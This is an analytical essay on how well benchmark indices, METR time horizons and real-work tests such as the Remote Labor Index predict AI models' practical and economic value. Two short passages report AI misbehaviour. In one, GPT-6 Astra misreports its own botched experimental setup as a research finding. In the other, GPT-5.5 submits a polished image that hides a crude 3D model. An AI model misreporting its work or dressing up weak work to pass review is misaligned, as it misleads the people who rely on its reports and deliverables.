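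All three lie between the reference models or close to them. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, farther than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its position is an extrapolation. The ECI fixes the gap between the reference models at exactly 20 points, but the underlying gap is an estimate. If new data made that underlying gap 10% larger, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 would shrink from 24 points to about 22 without any change in either model.

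A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Adding programming benchmarks to the index would therefore tend to raise Anthropic's models relative to Google's. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

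Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. Developers have the most reason to train for widely used tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate some models' ECI values. It sees some evidence that companies releasing downloadable models train for benchmarks more. If so, those models are further behind than they appear on the index. Ho and colleagues say their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A rise in the ECI therefore shows that models improved at the kinds of tasks people put in benchmarks, which developers also train for.

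### Does capability have natural units?

Critics of capability scales make a more basic objection: nothing in the data shows that one ECI point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Take the exponential of every capability and difficulty, so that S = e^C and T = e^D. The formula becomes

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores. But models A, B and C, which were at 0, 2 and 4, are now at 1, 7.4 and 55. If they came out a year apart, progress was steady on one scale and explosive on the other, and no benchmark result could show which is right.

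The same problem arises with real measures. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, rises exponentially as the ECI rises linearly. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to models with both measurements and found that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 of their units, or about 4.5 ECI points. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI gave a figure of about 5 points per doubling when it launched the index. It calls the ECI linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

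Its reply to the critics is that changes in slope still show when progress speeds up or slows down. This is true of sudden changes, but not necessarily of gradual ones. If a model's capability suddenly starts rising twice as fast, it does so in any other smooth set of units too, because changing units stretches the scale equally just before and just after the break. But new units can also turn a straight line into an accelerating curve or the reverse, so a straight ECI trend over several years does not prove that progress was steady.

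Even a sudden break is informative only if the scale did not change at the same time, and many harder reasoning benchmarks appeared around the time of the first reasoning models. In the invented case, treating a slope of 2 as 1 doubles model C's apparent lead over B. If the fit similarly underestimates the slopes of newer benchmarks, it will show a speed-up that did not happen. Estimating every slope from the data is meant to prevent this, but it requires assuming that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. There is little reason to expect a chess test and a programming test to match that closely.

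Random noise can also produce a false speed-up. Ho and colleagues simulated years of benchmark scores to test how well their method detects a change of pace. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When the pace had not changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. If real speed-ups occurred in one period out of five and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of the speed-ups it detected would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detected speed-up as a reason to look at other evidence.

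### How METR measures capability in hours

METR gives its scale familiar units by timing people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it had people with relevant expertise work on a set of tasks and recorded how long they took. It then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to their success rates:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that difficulty here comes from human times, while in the ECI it is estimated from the models' scores.

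With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. The horizon refers to how long people would need for the tasks, and the model may finish much sooner.

Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold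 increases. Progress will seem to speed up as horizons pass through this range and then slow down, even if models improve at a constant rate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis bases a task's time on the people who finished it and treats that time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically slower or faster than typical experts by as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

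The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones. Their faster times would make the harder tasks look shorter than they are, so horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they really do.

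### Running out of hard tasks

The time horizon saturates like any other benchmark. Most of METR's original tasks took its human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and β is 1. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 80% of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon 89%. With 20 tasks of that length, the two models would differ by about two successes, which is well within the range of chance.

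METR has since enlarged the collection, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but models have improved quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubts that agents will still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and expects colleagues to struggle to write software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true time horizon. Agents had already made considerable progress on well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as building a web browser, and had done better than their measured horizons suggested.

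Critics also complain that METR's estimates are imprecise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Two models can still be distinguishable when their intervals overlap. Both attempt the same tasks, so an error in the estimate of how long a task takes humans affects both horizons, and METR could estimate the difference between the horizons more precisely than either one. But the intervals do limit what anyone can conclude from one new model's position on the chart.

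The title of METR's latest update, which Kinniment and colleagues released on 20 November 2026, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as rapidly improving and harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks, some estimated to take people far longer than the old ones and others more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at programming.

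Longer tasks raise the ceiling but are harder to calibrate. Timing several experts on a month-long project is expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would need. If those estimates are double the true times for only the longest tasks, they will exaggerate the horizons of the newest models. Growth will then look faster than it is, and the measured doubling time, which has so far been the most reliable part of METR's results, will be too short.

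Open-ended tasks pose a different problem because no program can mark the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that progress has been slower where success is hard to check. But when no model produces anything useful, the test is at its floor and reveals little about which models are closest to succeeding, just as a saturated test reveals little about which model is best.

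The update also includes the MCI, METR's own index of skills relevant to AI research. In principle, an index can include tasks that no person has been timed on, because their difficulty can be inferred from which models succeed. An index could therefore keep tracking progress on tasks too long for METR to time people on. Unlike a time horizon, though, it would not measure how much human work a model can do.

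## Do higher benchmark scores mean more real work gets done?

Models with higher benchmark scores get more real work done, but usually much less than their scores suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the ECI, and in November 2026 it matched or beat a paid professional on 41% of the freelance projects in one test. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

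### How a benchmark task differs from a job

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list what the new version must copy and what it can leave out, describe how a hidden program will check the result, and set a target of 5,000 times the original speed. At work, a colleague might only say that the code is too slow. The programmer would have to find out how much speed matters, what else depends on the code and whether anyone wants a rewrite.

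Self-contained tasks suit benchmarks because evaluators can score them automatically, which lets them test every new model quickly and without human reviewers. But automatic tests can't easily judge, for example, whether documentation is well written (METR, 2025). METR adds that RL also relies on automatic scoring, so models may be better at tasks that a program can score than at tasks it can't. In that case, benchmark scores would overstate how useful the models are in practice.

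### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, input files and the finished work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the model's work to be at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

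Fable 5.2's automation rate is 41.3%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 21%, although its ECI is only 5 points higher (174 against 169). With 240 projects, the standard error of each rate is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The two results are compatible because the RLI is now in the steep middle of its curve, where a small rise in ECI produces a large rise in score. The difference in automation rates is 0.97 in log-odds, or 0.19 per ECI point, which is close to the slope of ARC-AGI (0.21). At that slope, 5 ECI points would raise a score of 2.5% to only 6%, and a score of 80% to 91%.

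A longer comparison, starting from GPT-5, gives a similar answer. GPT-5's ECI is 150 by definition, and its RLI automation rate is 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the log-odds of automation rose by 3.7 while ECI rose by 24 points, or 0.15 per point. The RLI has risen roughly as expected for a hard benchmark on the index, so the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% isn't evidence that performance on real work suddenly began to improve faster than benchmark scores.

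Some of the rise comes from better test setups. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Anthropic may have used different budgets and tools for its later figures.

OpenAI's GDPval also compares models' work with professionals', on tasks from a wide range of occupations. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) mentions headlines announcing that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with human experts on GDPval, yet the same model's automation rate on the RLI was 2.5%. The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many RLI projects require design, video or audio software.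 A claim of human parity therefore applies only to the selection of tasks tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and similar benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance.

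Measured success also depends on who or what judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on four earlier models, which human evaluators had given a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

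Newer models are better at making work look finished, so an automated judge's scores can overstate the progress a client would see. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, which current models do unreliably. Even so, the automated judge ranked the models almost correctly.

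### Would a maintainer accept the change?

FrontierCode applies a similar standard to programming. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also defined what makes a change good enough to merge, or accept into the project. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution gets a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and fit with the existing code.

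Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria cover requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
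| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The stricter version separates the models much more, with Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 growing from 10 points to 28. A buyer who compared the two on the older version would have underestimated how much they differ on larger, less clearly specified jobs. Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic. That is 6 points above GPT-6 Astra, a much smaller lead than on the RLI, where Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Astra.

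These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still score below 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have passed them all, and probably more. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the one human programmers face. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in those original changes, so some of them would probably fail the benchmark.

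### Tasks from Epoch AI and OpenAI

Stewart reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to employees. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

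The 65% doesn't mean that Epoch AI is two-thirds of the way to automating these tasks. Suppose a task has ten essential criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. By the exact-match formula, the model completes 1.3% of such tasks at 65% per criterion, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%.

Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates that task. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

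OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers' daily work without human intervention. The table shows the estimates as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
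| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but on 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

The trend is harder to interpret than one on a fixed benchmark because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may avoid tasks they expect agents to fail, which raises the success rate, or try harder ones as agents improve, which hides progress. A task also counts as a failure here if the agent needed one short correction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Counting those tasks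 as successes would more than double the success rate for that period.

Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean doing more research. eWeek reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but computing power had also grown substantially, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. Naam converts a model's ECI score into a time horizon at 80% success, then divides it by the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time inside a company. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

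Those ratios use the ECI scores of models matched to each company's data. Naam also makes the comparison using the best model from any company on 1 September. Its projected horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the same internal figures were used for the smaller ratios, the matched models' projected horizons are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

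We can roughly check the 12-minute figure using the success rates in the table above. If we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fit METR's formula to the October rates, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. But 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in this calculation, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

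Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts imply, but this conclusion depends on using the 80% horizon. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown by only about 30%. Judging from these four figures alone, agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

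#### The choice of index

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. A 33-fold gap is five doublings of the time horizon, and each doubling corresponds to 4.5 to 5 ECI points. To explain the whole gap, a model's ECI score would have to be about 24 points too high. That is the distance from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, and it is larger than any plausible scoring error.

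The conversion from ECI points to hours is less certain, because researchers fitted it to models from 2025 and earlier. If each doubling of the horizon beyond GPT-5's took 7 points instead of 5, GPT-6 Astra's projected horizon would be about half as long. The human times behind METR's horizons add another possible error, which ErnestScribbler found could be a factor of 2.3. Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so the increase from 12 minutes to 30, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the ratio, would take little extra ability.

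#### Anthropic's possible lead

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This matters for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's agents with the best model from anywhere. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matched models.

Outsiders can't calculate a ratio for Anthropic because, as dprkay notes, METR could share almost none of its data on the company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In those sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The models have improved since, but the study gives no sign that Anthropic's customers were handing over whole jobs at that time.

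#### Tasks that cannot be done

The most serious objection is that some tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent for an analysis when the data don't exist, or for a change that needs someone else's approval. If more than 20% of tasks are like this, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. The table leaves out the impossible tasks, repeats the October calculation under different assumptions, and compares the result with the projected 6.6 hours.

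| Share of tasks that cannot be done | 80% horizon on the others | Projected horizon as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% | 34 minutes | 12 |
| 25% | 58 minutes | 7 |
| 40% | 2.4 hours | 3 |

OpenAI's figures don't show which row is right. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those tasks were impossible. For tasks involving the code that serves finished models, at most 75% were impossible.

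Several moderate errors could together remove much of the gap. If the conversion to hours is too high by a factor of 2, the human times are off by a factor of 2.3, and impossible tasks account for another factor of 2, the ratio falls from 33 to about 4. But nobody knows whether all three errors inflate the ratio, and even a fourfold gap would be large. Naam is probably right that time horizons overstate what agents can do alone in an ordinary workplace, but 33 is a poor estimate of how much they overstate it.

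A single task length may also be the wrong way to describe what models can do across mixed work. On the RLI, models' success rates don't fall as projects take professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of a task that is quick for a professional but still beyond the models, while they finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours.

### When gains carry over to work

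Benchmark gains carry over best to work that resembles the benchmark, with clear instructions, all the necessary files and a result someone can check. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. The benchmark also has to match the field of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra 2 ECI points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points below it in software engineering. A company choosing a programming agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

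Benchmark scores rise faster than the amount of real work AI gets done when a task's requirements are unstated or when partly correct work has to be redone. This can also happen when a program grades the output. Real work can then catch up quickly, as it did with Epoch AI's charts, because the last few improvements turn a draft that needs correcting into one people can use.

Benchmark scores can understate gains in real work when a benchmark has run out of hard tasks, as METR's did for agents on long, well-specified projects. People whose work is easy may not notice even a real gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Opus 5.5 already did the everyday work well enough, but Fable 5.2 succeeded twice as often on the RLI's harder projects.

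## What can loss and benchmark scores say about the economic value of AI products?

Loss and benchmark scores help estimate how reliably an AI product will do a task, but they are a poor guide to what a company will earn from it. A small gain in reliability can make an unusable product worth buying, but the company may earn nothing from even a large gain if a rival sells an equally good model for less.

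### From a score to a profit

Several other quantities lie between a benchmark score and a profit, and most of them depend on things that no benchmark measures.

| Quantity | What else it depends on | What loss and scores add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on a task | Instructions, tools, likeness to the benchmark | A good deal, if the tasks are similar |
| Cost per completed task | Tokens used, retries, time spent checking | The success rate only |
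| Adoption | Trust, habit, fit with existing software | Which models are worth trying |
| Price | What rivals charge for similar quality | Whether the model has a lead |
| Revenue | Price and amount of use | Nothing directly |
| Profit | Cost of computing, research and sales | Nothing directly |

Pretraining loss is less directly related to profit than a benchmark score is, because post-training and the harness also affect how well the product works. A base model with lower loss can still reduce costs, for instance if it needs less reasoning to reach the same answer.

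### Why value can rise faster than scores

When an agent repairs software or books a trip, one wrong step can ruin the job, just as one wrong token ruins an exact-match answer. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a job of

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
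| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If an agent's score on a benchmark of single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gain is less than one point, but the agent could complete jobs ten times as long. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the jobs it can complete, so each further doubling needs a smaller gain in the score.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Employers often pay people for their time. If an agent's value also depends on the length of the jobs it can complete, small gains on short tasks could be worth a lot. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

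Sinha and colleagues tested models on a very simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the seven models they tried first were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

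Accuracy fell as the task went on, both because the model had more text to process and because its earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained more errors, the model made more errors on turn 100. Larger models did better with long, error-free histories, but they too did worse when the history contained mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

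These two causes affect value differently. The formula counts only the steps before the first error, so errors that follow from earlier ones do not shorten the run, but they make the result more expensive to repair because whoever checks it may find dozens of errors instead of one. Declining accuracy in a long text does shorten the run. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 36 steps without an error, compared with 69 at a constant 1%.

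Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. If errors were independent, the models' success rates per step would be about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single steps.

The task Sinha and colleagues used, adding numbers, is far simpler than most work, and they call improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. Their measure also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. A coding agent can run tests and fix what fails, so it may complete much longer jobs than its error rate per step suggests.

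### What checking costs

A customer pays for a finished job, including the time someone spends checking it. Suppose a job takes an employee four hours and costs $240 at $60 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $5, and checking it takes 55 minutes, which costs another $55. If the check finds an error, the employee does the job from scratch. If nobody checks, each error costs the company $2,000 later.

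| Agent's success rate | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking | Best saving on $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $252 | $1,605 | none |
| 50% | $180 | $1,005 | $60 |
| 80% | $108 | $405 | $132 |
| 95% | $72 | $105 | $168 |
| 99% | $62 | $25 | $215 |
| 99.9% | $60 | $7 | $233 |

Below a 25% success rate, the agent saves nothing. Between 25% and about 97%, each extra point of success saves $2.40. Above that, the company can stop checking the agent's work, and each point saves $20. Going from 95% to 99% therefore saves more than going from 80% to 95%.

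At best, a benchmark supplies the first column. The other numbers depend on the customer. If an unnoticed error cost $200,000 instead of $2,000, the company would have to keep checking the agent's work until the agent succeeded 99.97% of the time. One customer could therefore save far more than another by using the same model.

### One weak step

Value can also rise more slowly than scores when one part of a job is much harder for the model than the rest. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 99 steps but only 50% of the time on the last, which might be judging what a client wants. The agent completes 45% of such jobs. Halving its error rate on the 99 easier steps raises the completion rate to only 48%. Improving its success rate on the hard step to 90% instead raises the completion rate to 82%, although the average success rate per step goes up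 by just 0.4 points.

A benchmark that leaves out the hard step, perhaps because no program can grade it, would show the first improvement and miss the second.

### What better models do for workers

Two experiments measured how workers' output changes with the model they use. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 short tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 models. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model reduced the time per task by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1%. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the time per task by 21.1% for translators who had been slower without AI, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

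These results suggest that the same reduction in loss becomes more valuable as loss falls. In the earlier illustration of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, three successive tenfold increases in compute reduced loss by 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15. If each increase cuts translation time by the same percentage, the percentage saved per unit of loss is nearly twice as large for the third increase as for the first. But this holds only if translation time follows the same trend beyond the models tested.

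In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6% reduction, but that estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.31), so the experiment provides little evidence about how much of the gain came from scale.

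The gains also depended on the kind of work. For analysis and writing, time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the estimated drop was 4.8%, which could be due to chance. Participants used a chat website with limited access to tools, so Merali cautions that the experiment may understate what models can do on such tasks.

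The most surprising result is that people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used, averaging about 4.3 on a seven-point scale. When the models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and made those of the strongest models worse.

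Merali suggests that this happens because people bring the model's work back towards their own level. A lack of incentive doesn't explain it, because a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay, and participants with the strongest models would often have earned more by submitting the model's work unchanged. If Merali is right, a company that sells a writing assistant could greatly improve its model without improving its customers' documents, although customers might finish them sooner.

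Merali extrapolates from the time savings to a 20% rise in American productivity over ten years. The estimate is the product of three numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%), and the average productivity gain on those tasks (175%). I think the last number is too high, because this formula should use the share of costs that AI saves. A worker who produces 175% more per hour reduces the labour cost of each task by 64%. Using 64% instead gives a productivity rise of about 7%.

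### Rivals and prices

A company can't charge for all the value its model creates if customers can get similar quality elsewhere. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models by the token. In December 2025, an index of benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in the logarithm of prices. A model one point higher on the index cost 3.9% more on average, but models with nearly the same score could differ in price by up to a factor of 100.

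Whether other companies could run the model mattered much more. Models with downloadable parameters cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, because any company with enough computing power can offer them. Yet they made up only about a quarter of the tokens used. Customers who chose closed models may have cared about support, privacy or abilities that the index doesn't measure.

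Many customers don't need the best model. At least 90% of tokens came from models well below the top of the index. Programmers used more capable models than translators did, so a record score matters more to a company that sells programming tools than to one that sells translation.

A lead that brings in money may not last long. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter. At that rate, the lowest cost of matching a new record falls to about a ninth in six months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology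 remove it.

Lower prices increase use, but not necessarily revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts a model's price by 1%, use of that model from that provider rises by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so the provider's revenue hardly changes. Some of the extra use probably comes from customers who leave other providers, so total use would rise by less if every provider cut prices at once. Over several years, use could rise more as customers find new applications for cheap models.

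### How Zhu turns scores into a price index

Economists who measure prices must decide how much of a change in price reflects a change in quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on benchmark scores. The study covers text and code models that developers buy by the token, and it links 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 scores.

The simplest approach is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month. Suppose a company sells a model for $2 per million tokens, then adds a much better one at the same price. Neither model's price changes, so the index stays flat, even though customers now get more for $2. A hedonic index instead estimates how price varies with quality, then calculates how the price of a fixed level of quality changes over time.

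From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model indices fell by 0.07 a year in the logarithm of the price, or about 7%. Zhu's main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. It fell even though the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, because the models on sale became more capable. Valued at the going price of capability, that improvement contributed a fall of 0.58 a year, and 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

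The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so an investor who assumed a steady fall of 40% a year would have been wrong for those seven months.

#### Why equal rankings can give different prices

Zhu then tested how much the result depends on the benchmarks. Ten of them link older models to newer ones, and six of these behaved differently for models from different years, which could happen if questions had leaked into training data. Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six. The models' ranking hardly changed (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated fall in price became much smaller.

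The table shows the annual fall in log price under three ways of handling uncertainty in the models' capability. The first draws many possible values for each model from the range that fits its scores. The second moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month. The third treats every estimate as exact.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
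|---|---|---|---|
| Many possible values (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Under the main method, the difference of 0.17 could be due to chance. Under the other two it could not.

This can happen even when the ranking of the models stays the same. Suppose model A has a capability of 0 and costs $1, and model B has a capability of 1 and costs $2, so the price doubles with each unit of capability. Later, model C arrives with a capability of 2 and also costs $2. At the old rate it would have cost $4, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. Now suppose a different set of benchmarks puts C at 1.5, which still ranks it first. At the old rate it would have cost $2.83, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by only 29%.

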